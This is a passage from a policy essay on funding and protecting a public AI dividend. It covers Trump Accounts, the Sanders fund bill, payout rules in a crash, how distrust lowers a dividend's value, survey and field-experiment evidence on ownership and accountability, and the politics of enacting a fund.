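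In October 2026 the Treasury automatically enrolled more than 60 million children in Trump Accounts (PBS News, *Trump Accounts expand to millions of children, but new rules raise questions*, 2026). That brought the total to roughly 70 million (Cirrone, *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children*, 2026), although parents must claim an account before they can access the money. On 1 December the accounts held more than $9 billion (White House, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*, 2026), or about $130 per child. If a newborn's $1,000 grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 at 18, enough to pay $120 a year at the same rate of return.

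Trump Accounts could receive AI shares as gifts. In July, the Treasury Department opened the accounts to large donations of listed shares (*Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts*, 2026). Elon Musk and his company SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, will give two shares to every active account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026). Reuters reported in November that a founder of Anthropic also plans a large gift (*Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026).

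Children will own whatever they receive, but they will receive it only if philanthropists give it. Trammell and Ho's ordering has philanthropy at one end and ownership near the other, and these gifts combine the two.

Trump Accounts could also receive a government stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* mentions them as one possible place for the 5% of OpenAI that the company may hand over, and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress. At the November valuation, the stake would amount to a one-time contribution of about $890 per account. The current rules on donated stock would exclude it because OpenAI isn't listed. A fund made up only of AI companies wouldn't qualify either, since the law behind the IRS proposals rules out indexes of a single industry.

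The Treasury has already banned the early sale of donated shares. Almazora (2026) explains in *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test* that families cannot refuse these shares. They generally cannot sell them for five years, or until the end of the year the child turns 17 if that comes sooner. A company's worsening finances do not lift the ban. A trustee that sells too early must buy back the same number of shares.

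For a few years, this prevents a repeat of Russia's street sales, but it leaves children dependent on how one company performs. It also protects the donor, because a wave of selling would lower the share price. According to the regulations, donors hope that families will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation". Millions of families who felt that way about an AI company might be less willing to see it regulated, which would give voters the same conflict of interest as the government.

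The rules are temporary and may not last. Almazora quotes a tax strategist who sees room for a legal challenge, because forcing a child to keep a share looks like an investment decision. The Treasury issued the rules less than three months after the accounts opened, so ownership in a child's name has not protected families from new conditions on what the account holds.

Congress could turn the accounts into a large scheme, since it can contribute to whole classes of children without a yearly limit. If it put in the Sanders fund's $350 billion every year, each of 72 million children would get about $4,860 a year. A child who received this from birth would have about $137,000 at 18, assuming returns of 5% after inflation. Withdrawing 5% a year would then give her about $6,800 a year before tax, nearly seven times the Sanders dividend.

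The translator would get nothing, because she is 45. Her children would have to wait, and anyone who turned 18 soon after the scheme began would have little. Personal ownership also protects only money already paid in. A later Congress could not easily empty a twelve-year-old's account, but it could stop further payments, and children born after that would own no shares.

### What a payout rule does in a crash

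Suppose a $7 trillion fund pays $1,023 to each of 342 million people at the start of a year, then loses half of its remaining value. After that, it earns 8% a year and can sell shares whenever it needs cash. The state could keep paying the same sum, pay 5% of the fund's current value, or pay 5% of its average value over five years, including the current one. The table shows the payment per person and the fund's value just before each payment.

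| Year | Fixed sum | Fund | 5% of current value | Fund | 5% of five-year average | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,023 | $7.0tn | $1,023 | $7.0tn | $1,023 | $7.0tn |
| 2 | $1,023 | $3.3tn | $486 | $3.3tn | $916 | $3.3tn |
| 3 | $1,023 | $3.2tn | $499 | $3.4tn | $806 | $3.3tn |
| 6 | $1,023 | $2.8tn | $539 | $3.7tn | $476 | $3.3tn |
| 10 | $1,023 | $2.1tn | $597 | $4.1tn | $503 | $3.6tn |
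| 17 | $830 | $0.3tn | $714 | $4.9tn | $613 | $4.4tn |

The fixed sum empties the fund in year 17, although it looks safest to the people who receive it. A child born the following year gets nothing. Paying 5% of current value keeps the fund alive but halves people's payments just when a crash may have cost them their jobs. Averaging gives them about four years to adjust but makes later payments smaller.

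Voters might still prefer the fixed sum. Until year 26, it would have paid more in total to anyone who received it from the start, and most older people would have little reason to care what happened after that.

A state can make a fixed sum safe by starting lower. To survive this crash, the fund would have to satisfy:

(7,000 − *P*) × 0.5 = *P* × 1.08 ÷ 0.08

*P* is the yearly payout in billions of dollars. The left side is what remains after the crash, and the right side is the smallest fund that can pay *P* for ever at 8% returns. The yearly payout is therefore $250 billion, or about $731 per person. People would give up $292 a year in good times for a payment that a 50% crash could not stop, though inflation would still erode it and a deeper crash could still exhaust the fund.

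The Sanders bill bases its 5% payout on the average of the fund's twelve month-end values in the same fiscal year. If the fund fell steadily from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion over that year, the payout would be about $746 per person, and the following year it would fall to about $510 if prices stayed down. Averaging over only twelve months gives families little time to adjust. The exact amount would also be unknown until the last day of the year, so Congress would have to vote on an estimate or pay late.

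### Whether it is right to bind later voters

Paine gave the best-known statement of the democratic objection. In *Rights of Man* (1791) he attacked "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave" and argued that each generation must be free to act for itself. A few years later he proposed a national fund that would make payments for ever. He may have seen no contradiction, because he regarded the payments as a debt to each new generation rather than a policy it might want to change.

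Later voters may have good reasons to change the dividend. If a constitution guaranteed every American an equal share and AI then destroyed 5 million jobs, voters could not redirect the money to the people who needed it most. Athens could not have built its fleet if an earlier generation had guaranteed each citizen the ten drachmae.

Governments already bind later voters when they borrow. A thirty-year bond commits taxpayers who are not yet born, and few people call it undemocratic, but the bondholder gave the government money in exchange for the promise. A promised dividend resembles such a debt if AI companies built their models from common knowledge, because the public then supplied something too. If the dividend is only a generous policy, a later majority is as entitled to end it as the earlier one was to adopt it.

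The objection is much weaker against a rule that protects the principal. A government that sells the fund and spends the proceeds in one year also takes a choice away from later voters, who cannot reverse it. A ban on spending the principal restricts each generation a little so that the next one still has a fund to make decisions about. Guaranteeing the payment has no such justification, because a Congress that pays no dividend this year leaves next year's Congress free to pay one.

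A state could protect the dividend by delaying cuts instead of forbidding them. Norway's parliament cannot vote on a proposed constitutional amendment until after the next election. A similar delay for dividend cuts would give voters a chance to remove the politicians who wanted them. The rule could let a two-thirds majority waive the delay in an emergency. In the United States, an ordinary law could not bind later Congresses to this rule, so it would have to be in the Constitution.

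Delays and constitutional clauses would restrain a government that still obeyed courts and held fair elections, but they would do little against the kind Drago and Laine fear, which no longer needs its people. In the near term, the likelier threat is an ordinary government trimming the payment to balance its budget. The most practical protection against that is a percentage rule that pays automatically until a legislature votes in public to change it.

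## How trust in the state changes what a dividend is worth

An automatic payout rule makes a government less likely to stop paying. But citizens have to judge that risk for themselves, and a dividend they expect to lose is worth much less to them than its stated amount.

### How doubt lowers the value

As an illustration, suppose a state promises a citizen $1,000 a year for ever, rising with prices, and savings earn 3% a year after inflation. If she is certain that the payments will continue, the promise is worth about $33,000 to her, because that sum invested at 3% would produce $1,000 a year. If she expects a 10% chance each year that the payments will end for good, it is worth only about $6,900. The formula is:

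value = yearly payment × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*r* + *p*)

Here *r* is the interest rate and *p* is the chance that the payments end in any given year.

| Expected chance of ending each year | Value of $1,000 a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | $33,300 |
| 1% | $24,800 |
| 2% | $19,600 |
| 5% | $11,900 |
| 10% | $6,900 |
| 20% | $3,500 |

Even a 2% chance each year that the dividend will end removes about 40% of its value. Most of the loss comes from distant payments. The payment due in twenty years is worth $554 today to someone certain of receiving it and $67 to someone who sees a 10% risk each year that the dividend will end.

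The formula also applies to a dividend that continues but loses value. A payment that loses 10% of its purchasing power every year is worth the same $6,900. Iran's government never cancelled its monthly payment, but the payment lost roughly 16% of its purchasing power a year up to 2017.

Distrust also reduces what the state gets for its money. To pay each person $1,000 a year forever from a fund that earns 3%, the state has to set aside about $33,000 per person, whether or not people believe the promise. If they see a 10% risk each year that the payments will end, they value the promise at about $6,900. Giving each person $33,000 of shares in their own name would cost the state the same, and people would probably value the shares much more highly.

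Distrust also makes political bargains harder. Suppose a law that speeds up the use of AI would cost a worker $20,000 in lost pay over her lifetime, and the government offers her the dividend in return. She should accept if she is certain of the payments but refuse if she sees a 10% risk to them, even if the government intends to pay.

Doubt also gives voters a reason to empty the fund. Suppose they can take $1,000 each now or leave it invested at 5% and receive an extra $50 a year for ever. A voter who trusts the state values the extra payments at about $1,670, so she leaves the money invested. A voter who sees a 10% risk each year that the payments will end values them at about $350, so she takes the cash, which helps to bring about the end she feared.

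A government can therefore do more for citizens by making a dividend safer than by making it bigger. Doubling the payment to $2,000 would raise its value to the doubtful citizen from $6,900 to $13,800. Cutting the risk she sees from 10% to 2% would raise it to $19,600 without changing the payment. Lowering the risk she sees helps her only if the real risk falls as well, because a citizen who wrongly trusts a promise may plan around money she never receives.

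Nobody has measured how likely people think an AI dividend would be to end in a given year, and 10% may be too high. If Alaska's dividend had faced a 10% chance of ending each year, it would have had about a 1% chance of lasting from 1982 until now. But inflation and cuts have shrunk it, so a cautious citizen would worry more about the payment shrinking than ending.

### Public services at home, cash from a global fund

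The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. The project, which promotes public input into AI policy, ran the survey with Windfall Trust as the eighth round of the Global Dialogues series.

Two of the results seem to contradict each other. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services, such as health care, education, transport and housing, while cash came last with 10%. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services.

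The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. Other answers fit this reading. More respondents distrusted their government to do what is right (56%) than trusted it (27%). The most common worry about an AI wealth fund was corruption in handing out the money (49%), while 32% named government interference.

Distrust cannot be the whole explanation. Even if all of the 56% who distrusted their government chose cash, at least 11% of respondents chose it without distrusting their government. The two questions also differ in ways unrelated to trust, since one is about what a community should have and the other is about how an international body should deliver help. A global fund has no hospitals or schools and would struggle to run them in 64 countries, but it could send money to people's phones, so someone who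 trusted their own government completely might still give both answers.

A better test would be whether people who distrust their government chose cash more often than people who trust it. The project's article doesn't make this comparison, but researchers could, because the project has published its data. Distrust probably explains some of the gap, and the change of question could easily explain most of it.

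Neither question is about a national dividend. The one about communities comes closer, and its result is discouraging for advocates of cash payments. But free housing and health care could be worth far more than $1,000 a year, so respondents may have been comparing a large benefit with a small or unspecified one. The 10% might have been higher if the question had named a sum.

The sample also limits what the survey can show. The project recruited people online through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Two thirds of them were under 35, most lived in cities, and 98% came across AI at least once a week. The survey averaged about 16 people per country, so it provides almost no information about any single country. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls the series' samples representative of the globe, but the article on the eighth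 round says that round was not a nationally representative poll.

### Whom to pay and who should decide

Survey respondents were also asked why people should share in AI wealth. The most common reason, chosen by 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Compensation for lost jobs came second at 32%, and only 13% chose payment for the personal data used to train AI. Compensation led in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and by more in the Middle East and North Africa, where 50% chose it.

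The most popular reason for sharing supports equal payments, but most of the same respondents wanted to target the money. If the budget were limited, 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need rather than a little to everyone. 64% would begin in the poorest regions even if AI had not caused the poverty there, and 65% would start where need is greatest even if that slowed distribution. These answers are based on need, which is not among the three reasons for sharing. People may believe that everyone owns AI's gains and still think the poorest owners should be paid first.

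Targeting would also rely on officials whom most of these respondents distrust. An equal payment is less generous to the poor, but citizens can check it themselves, because anyone who receives less than her neighbour knows something is wrong.

Just over half of respondents (52%) preferred a small team of experts to run a global fund at the start, but 69% wanted a large representative council once it operated worldwide. Asked how to choose the council's members, 48% favored selection for expertise, 34% election and 11% government appointment. The Sanders bill relies on presidential appointments, which are closest to the least popular method. An expert council might reassure people who fear corruption, but not those who expect a legislature to divert the payout.

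Many respondents would prefer a guaranteed job to even a perfectly safe dividend. Offered two futures in which AI does most tasks, 52% preferred guaranteed jobs with shorter hours and 39% preferred a guaranteed income. In North America the split was 47% to 41%. Those who preferred jobs mostly talked about identity, purpose and social contact. For them, $1,000 a year from a dividend is worth less than $1,000 from work, however much they trust the government.

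### American confidence in politicians

Better evidence on American opinion comes from a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39%, the largest group, trusted neither party to do a good job. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) adds that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. An NBC News poll from the spring also found that voters trusted neither party on the issue (The Washington Times, 2026).

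These polls asked about AI policy in general, and people who distrust politicians on AI may still expect them to keep paying a dividend. About eight in ten respondents to the September poll wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, so people can have little confidence in the government and still want it to act.

A dividend has to survive changes of government, so trusting one party is not enough. Suppose a Democrat is certain that her own party would never stop the payments but thinks there is a 20% chance they would stop in any year when Republicans govern. If she expects each party to govern half the time, she would put the average risk at about 10% a year. Her Republican neighbour may make the same calculation with the parties reversed, and both would value the dividend at far less than $33,000.

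A body that neither party controls might do better, and one survey offers a little indirect support for this. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI systems. Among those who picked an institution, partnerships between countries or between government and companies were more popular than the US government alone. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat that as having no opinion, but some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. The survey also asked about running AI systems, which is a different job from paying out money.

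### Whether visible payments build trust

In principle, a government could earn trust simply by paying every year. A citizen might think it equally likely that her state is reliable, with a 2% chance of ending the dividend each year, or unreliable, with an 18% chance. At the start, $1,000 a year is worth about $11,800 to her, the average of its value in the two cases. An unreliable state would have only a 14% chance of making ten payments in a row, so after ten payments she should be about 86% sure that hers is reliable. The same $1,000 a year is then worth about $17,300 to her.

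Citizens first have to notice the payments, and carbon tax rebates show how easily people miss them. Some governments tax fossil fuels and return much of the revenue to the public in equal sums. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied Canada and Switzerland, the only two countries that had such rebates at the time.

Switzerland has paid its carbon tax rebate since 2008 as a discount on health insurance bills. In 2019 it was worth 5.35 francs a month to every resident. After more than ten years, only 12% of people surveyed knew that the public got the tax revenue back, and 85% did not know about the discount on their own bills.

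Canada's federal government introduced a carbon tax and rebate in 2019 in provinces without an adequate carbon price. It first paid the rebate as a credit on one adult's income tax return, and about 80% of households received more than they paid in carbon tax. Just after the first rebates, 75% of respondents in Saskatchewan and 55% in Ontario knew they had received one. People also underestimated the amount. In Saskatchewan the average guess was C$268, but the true average was C$444.

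The rebate did little to raise support for the carbon tax. Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Support ended within two percentage points of where it started in Ontario and rose by five points in Saskatchewan, to 32%. Party loyalty mattered much more. By the last survey, 75% of Liberal supporters in Ontario backed carbon pricing, compared with 32% of Conservatives.

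People may not have known about the money, so the researchers ran an experiment with 605 people in the two provinces. They showed half of them a copy of a tax return with their own household's rebate marked. This did not increase support for the tax, and it made people more likely to believe that the rebate didn't cover what they paid. The effect on that belief was concentrated among Conservatives. In Switzerland, the researchers asked half of their respondents to fetch their insurance forms and then showed them where the discount appeared. Support for the existing tax rose modestly, but support for a higher tax and a larger rebate did not.

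These experiments tested how learning about a rebate affected support for a carbon tax, not trust in government. Hammond had found in Alaska that almost nobody remembered a tax credit, but the experiments suggest that telling people about a dividend may not win them over if they have already decided the policy is bad.

Canada later made the payment more visible. From July 2022 the government sent it separately every three months, and in 2024 it renamed it the Canada Carbon Rebate so that people would recognise it. By then a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax" anyway. In March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, set the consumer carbon tax to zero from 1 April, and the last rebates went out in April. His party won the election on 28 April. Ending the payment had not been politically dangerous, even though most recipients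 were probably getting more than they paid in carbon tax.

An AI dividend might fare better, depending on how the state funded it. Canadians saw the carbon tax whenever they bought petrol but the rebate only four times a year. A dividend funded by a token tax could have the same weakness, because users would notice the price of their AI subscriptions every month. If the state funded the dividend from shares, most people would see no bill, as in Alaska, where voters defended the payment for decades. For a family of four, the Sanders dividend would also be about five times as large as the Ontario rebate, and so harder to overlook. But if one party created the dividend, many supporters of the other might still doubt that they were gaining from it.

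### Whether people watch money they think is theirs

Trust would matter less if citizens monitored the fund themselves. Rentier state theory predicts that they won't unless the money comes from their taxes. Researchers have tested this on individuals, mainly in poor countries where local government depends on oil, mining or aid.

One of the first such tests took place in 2010 in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, randomly divided 1,863 people from 93 villages into groups. One group paid a pretend tax to the district and heard how much of the budget came from taxes. The other paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls such as oil revenue and central government grants. In the months before an election, everyone could send a postcard about the district's leader.

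The pretend tax increased the share of people willing to monitor the budget by five percentage points and the share who used the postcard to express dissatisfaction by six. It did not make people more likely to take part in politics overall. Paler attributes the effects partly to people's stronger feeling that the budget belonged to them. A later team reran the analysis on the original data and reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications. The database still lists the outcome as a failure.

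A dividend pays people instead of taxing them, so it would have to create that feeling in some other way. In *Owning It*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) tried to do this with a game in Uganda. A "leader" divided a fund of ten units of money between herself and a "citizen". If the leader passed on too little, the citizen could pay one unit to make her lose four. Citizens stated in advance the smallest share they would accept, usually about half of the fund.

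Citizens who had paid half of their earnings into the fund as a tax demanded about 0.4 units more than citizens who had paid nothing. Those who had paid nothing but heard that five of the ten units were their own share of the country's oil money also demanded about 0.4 units more, and the result for foreign aid was similar. But when the researchers said only that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans, citizens demanded no more than before. If this carries over to real politics, telling an American that her share of the fund is $20,000 would raise her demands more than telling her that the public owns half of the AI industry.

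It carried over only in part. The same researchers surveyed 2,514 Ugandans and told some of them how much their household would have received if the government had divided ten years of oil or aid money equally, much as Alaska shares its income. These people then planned how they would have spent it. Household heads who did this felt more strongly that the money was theirs, by about 0.3 standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical gap between a person's answer and the average).

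On average, however, they took no more action. The researchers offered them four small ways to act, such as directing a donation to an anti-corruption group or paying for a text message to get information about government spending. People who felt they had little political influence did act somewhat more, but I would not rely on this finding, because it was only marginally significant and the researchers had predicted a larger effect among people who felt they had more influence. The researchers suggest that some people may have felt discouraged when they heard about huge sums they had never received.

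A survey experiment in Peruvian mining districts was even more discouraging. In *Public Resources and Accountability*, Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) could strengthen people's feeling of ownership over local taxes only slightly, and over mining money not at all. Those who felt more ownership of taxes said they intended to monitor their local government, but they did nothing that demanded more of them. People who believed that the budget came from taxes were also more likely to ask the mayor for private favours than people who believed it came from mining. Citizens who feel that public money is theirs may therefore want a larger share of it rather than a more honest budget.

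Other results cast doubt on whether people treat taxes and windfalls differently. In Ghana and Uganda, about half of the people in another experiment signed petitions or gave money to have government revenue scrutinised, and they were equally likely to do so for taxes, oil and aid. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues suggest two reasons in *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*. People may feel that they own all of the revenue, and value-added tax is hard to notice because shops include it in their prices. If governments responded to AI by replacing wage taxes with consumption taxes, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, citizens might notice less of what they pay and watch the budget less closely.

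These experiments all used pretend taxes, imagined payments or small games, and the researchers usually measured the effects straight away. None paid people a real dividend over several years, and Americans may respond differently from villagers in Java or Peru. Even so, the experiments give little reason to expect that a feeling of ownership would be enough to make citizens guard a fund.

Information may do more. Paler also told some people in Blora how the district had really spent its money. This raised the share who thought the government had performed worse than they expected by 44 percentage points, and the increase was about the same whether or not people had paid the pretend tax. Once they knew about the misuse, people in the windfall group were no more willing to tolerate it than those who had paid. Alvarado and colleagues also found that information about the size of a budget and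 a feeling of ownership worked better together.

A state could send every citizen a yearly statement showing the fund's value per person, the dividend under the full payout rule and the amount the legislature actually paid. If Congress diverted most of the Sanders payout to Medicare, the statement might show a full dividend of $1,023 and a payment of $29. Canada's experience suggests that supporters of the governing party might excuse the difference, but they would at least know about it.

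## Whether such a dividend could be enacted

A dividend has no recipients to defend it until it becomes law, but its opponents know from the start what they stand to lose. Alaskans became Hammond's "militant ring" only after the cheques began to arrive. The Sanders bill would cost the owners of AI companies about $7 trillion, while nobody yet relies on the $1,023 it might pay. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) rates eleven policies for advanced AI, judging feasibility separately from the effect on people's welfare. A dividend could easily fail on feasibility even if it would last for decades once it began.

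### The votes it would need

In the United States, the government would have to acquire the shares or the tax revenue and then decide to pay the money out. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under a law, so a president who obtained the shares by private agreement would still need Congress to pass one before paying citizens from them.

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Congress can pass taxes and spending with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but its rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. A levy on AI companies and an automatic payout might qualify. The Sanders bill's commission and its forced break-ups probably would not. Reconciliation might therefore raise the money without the control over companies that Sanders also wants.

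A president can veto either kind of bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so until then an AI dividend almost certainly needs his signature, whichever party controls Congress.

### The White House talks

In February 2025, Trump ordered his administration to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but it had not set one up by June 2026, according to The Center Square. Axios reported in June 2026 that Altman had privately raised the idea of a version for AI with officials over the previous year, before OpenAI published its proposal in April. People in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%.

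Trump took up the idea in public on 5 June, a few days after Sanders announced his plan. He told reporters on Air Force One that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", and said Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success. When the reporters pointed out that a democratic socialist had proposed something similar, he replied that his voters and Sanders's were not far apart on economics.

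Fortune (2026) relays a report that Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supported a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers giving people equity to paying them cash. That would favour universal basic capital over a public dividend, but Trump's promise of $5,000 cheques before the midterm elections suggests that his preference is not very firm.

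The talks became more specific in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its stock. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes early talks held under rising political pressure. Under the proposal, other leading AI companies would also contribute 5%, and the pooled shares might work like Alaska's fund. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) puts OpenAI's contribution at $42.6 billion, based on its March valuation, and says it was unclear whether the company's rivals supported the idea.

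Trump already had a model in Intel. The government took about a tenth of the company in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, and Axios reported the following July that the shares had risen by nearly 400%. The stake was by then worth more than $40 billion, about as much as 5% of OpenAI at the March valuation. But the government acquired it under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmakers, and no such law covers AI developers. The gain came to roughly $100 for each American, but no rule required the government to pay any of it to citizens.

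By the autumn, even OpenAI's offer was in doubt. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that Altman had privately rejected the plan. Both accounts could be accurate if he supports a fund that every leading company pays into but won't let OpenAI contribute alone. In a TIME interview published on 1 October, Trump said of a national stake, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Neither side had announced an agreement by early December.

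### Voluntary gifts

Brad Gerstner, a technology investor who campaigned for what became Trump Accounts, has proposed a voluntary alternative to the Sanders levy. A voluntary plan is easier to put into effect than any bill, because Congress doesn't have to pass a new tax and Trump Accounts can already receive listed shares.

Relying on donations is easy, but it leads to a small and unreliable programme, because each donor decides how much to give and nobody can make it give again. Donations might even make a dividend harder to enact, because companies could cite them as evidence that the public already had a share.

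### The Sanders bill in Congress

Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4825, in the US Senate on 18 June with no cosponsors. He told reporters that he had discussed it with other senators but had not spoken to the White House, and he named no allies. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but noted that the general idea had supporters in the AI industry.

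Sanders's bill has not become law, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. He would then have to introduce it again. The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House of Representatives. Senators usually get round this by attaching their tax to a bill the House has already passed, but the House must still approve the amended bill.

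Altman requested a meeting with Sanders, and they spoke for nearly an hour in the senator's office in early June (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*). Altman said he could not support a 50% stake but wanted to work with Sanders to promote public ownership in general. Sanders wanted half because it would give the public decision-making power, and he objected to the AI industry's growing spending on elections. Sanders's spokesman said Altman had made no commitments.

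Altman's 5% and Sanders's 50% differ in how much control they would give citizens, as well as how much money. A shareholder with 5% can collect money but can rarely decide anything, while one with half the votes can block any decision that needs a majority. A compromise at 20% would pay citizens four times as much as Altman's offer but would not give them the control that Sanders considers essential.

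### What the companies and their investors want

A simple calculation shows why a company might volunteer 5% and fight 50%. If a company gives a fraction *s* of itself to the government, the remaining owners break even when

required rise in company value = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1

If a company gives the government a 5% stake, its value has to rise by 5.3% for existing shareholders to break even. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is about $66 billion. Friendlier regulation or an earlier release of a valuable model could conceivably be worth that much. With a 50% stake, the company's value would have to double, which few government favours could achieve.

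Companies also fear nationalisation, which they would consider worse than giving up a 5% stake. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told an interviewer in June that he had spent six months warning other executives that the government would nationalise them. He was especially critical of companies that blame AI for lay-offs they made for other reasons, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. An executive who shared Karp's fear might find it reasonable to give up 5% if doing so prevented nationalisation.

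But each company would rather have its rivals make the contribution. If OpenAI gave up 5% and public hostility to AI eased, Google and Anthropic would benefit without contributing. OpenAI therefore wants the other developers to join, which a law could require but a White House meeting could not. Anthropic has instead proposed accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

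Some investors told Axios that the 5% offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic considered it an attempt to win favour with the administration. Their doubts are understandable, because the offer would dilute their shares while the chief executive got the credit. David Sherman, a strategist at a smaller technology company that runs a decentralised cloud network, warned instead that a government stake would amount to an official endorsement of one AI company.

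### Divisions within both parties

Republicans might not vote for a fund, despite Trump's interest. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the Sanders plan on the morning of Trump's remarks as a step towards Chinese-style social control. Steve Bannon, whose podcast is popular with Trump's supporters, has spent months attacking AI companies over copyright, lost jobs and concentrated power. But a Republican who distrusts both AI companies and the government has little reason to want the government to own AI companies. Hostility to the companies could lead Republicans to vote for a levy, but it could just as well lead them to vote for strict regulation, or for Senator Josh Hawley's proposal to stop new data centres until developers agree to pay for their own power and water.

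Democrats are divided in other ways. Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax the energy that data centres use, Casar would tax tokens and computing power to create jobs, and Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wants shares in AI companies. Each plan would raise money from the same companies, but supporters of one need not support another. Democrats who support public ownership in principle may also hesitate to give Trump's appointees votes in the largest AI companies. In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer appeared with Altman at the site of a data centre that her team said would create more than 2,500 union construction jobs. Representative Rashida Tlaib, a fellow Democrat, called the project "disgusting".

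Workers have mixed interests too. An electrician who builds data centres gains from the AI boom before any dividend is paid, while a translator has already been hurt by it. ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, an interview with a scholar of employee ownership, proposes state funds alongside a national one, with the power to issue bonds and invest in AI software and infrastructure. It acknowledges that such a stake would not prevent AI from displacing workers and could only ease some of the harm.

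States could start their own funds without Congress, but they would have to borrow to buy shares at market prices. A state that borrowed $10 billion at 5% would make $300 million a year if the shares returned 8%, and would lose the same amount if they returned 2%. Many state constitutions restrict this kind of borrowing.

### Whether the companies are buying protection

The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman suspects that Altman's offer would benefit OpenAI more than the public. In Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, he argues that 5% could be a bargain if it protected OpenAI from regulation that would slow it down, or encouraged the government to ban Chinese models on national security grounds. He suggests that such a fund might amount to a bribe.

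The timing gives his argument some force, because OpenAI was offering shares to a government that was deciding when the company could sell its products. When the talks became public, the White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. The administration had also held up Anthropic's models with export controls, which it lifted after negotiations.

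Altman's supporters could reply that AI companies lobby for favourable rules anyway, and that the public would at least get something in return. If every leading developer contributed the same share, none would gain an advantage over the others, which answers the worry about favouritism between American companies. The worry about regulation would remain, because all the companies have similar interests there. A ban on Chinese models could also raise prices for the citizens who were supposed to benefit.

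### Whether ownership would give the public control

Schneier and his co-author accept both of Sanders's aims, public influence over AI and a share in its wealth, and do not reject public shareholding outright. They argue in Schneier on Security that AI billionaires support the idea because they expect to gain more from friendly policies than they give up in stock. They also cite American public pension funds, whose duty to earn returns has overwhelmed attempts to invest in the public interest.

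This is more convincing for a 5% stake than for a 50% stake. Altman refused to support the larger stake, which suggests he does not expect friendly policies to make up for it. A pension fund is also a poor guide to the Sanders plan, because pension managers have a legal duty to the fund's members, while the bill lets the commissioners put safety before profit. Schneier and his co-author still make the stronger argument about enactment. The small stake is the one that companies and Trump might accept, and it would give the government a reason to protect AI companies without enough votes to direct them.

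Cameron sees a contradiction in the larger version too. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but investors would pay less for companies whose largest owner had that aim. If share prices fell by 30%, the $7 trillion stake would be worth $4.9 trillion, and the first payment would be about $716. Sanders could reasonably say that preventing a disaster is worth $307 a person, but he would have to tell voters that pursuing this aim might lower their payments.

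### Whether a government can manage the shares

The Hoover Institution considers good management a harder problem than raising the money. It also warns that AI's value, unlike oil's, depends on private companies continuing to innovate. If the levy discouraged founders and investors, the many businesses that use AI products would also suffer, and slower productivity growth would leave less wealth to share.

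The history of Social Security shows that opposition to public shareholding can be broad. In the 1930s, business groups and Senator Vandenberg, who supported Social Security itself, worried about letting the government buy private shares, and many supporters of the New Deal shared their concerns. A modern fund could face the same alliance of business lobbies and people who otherwise favour redistribution.

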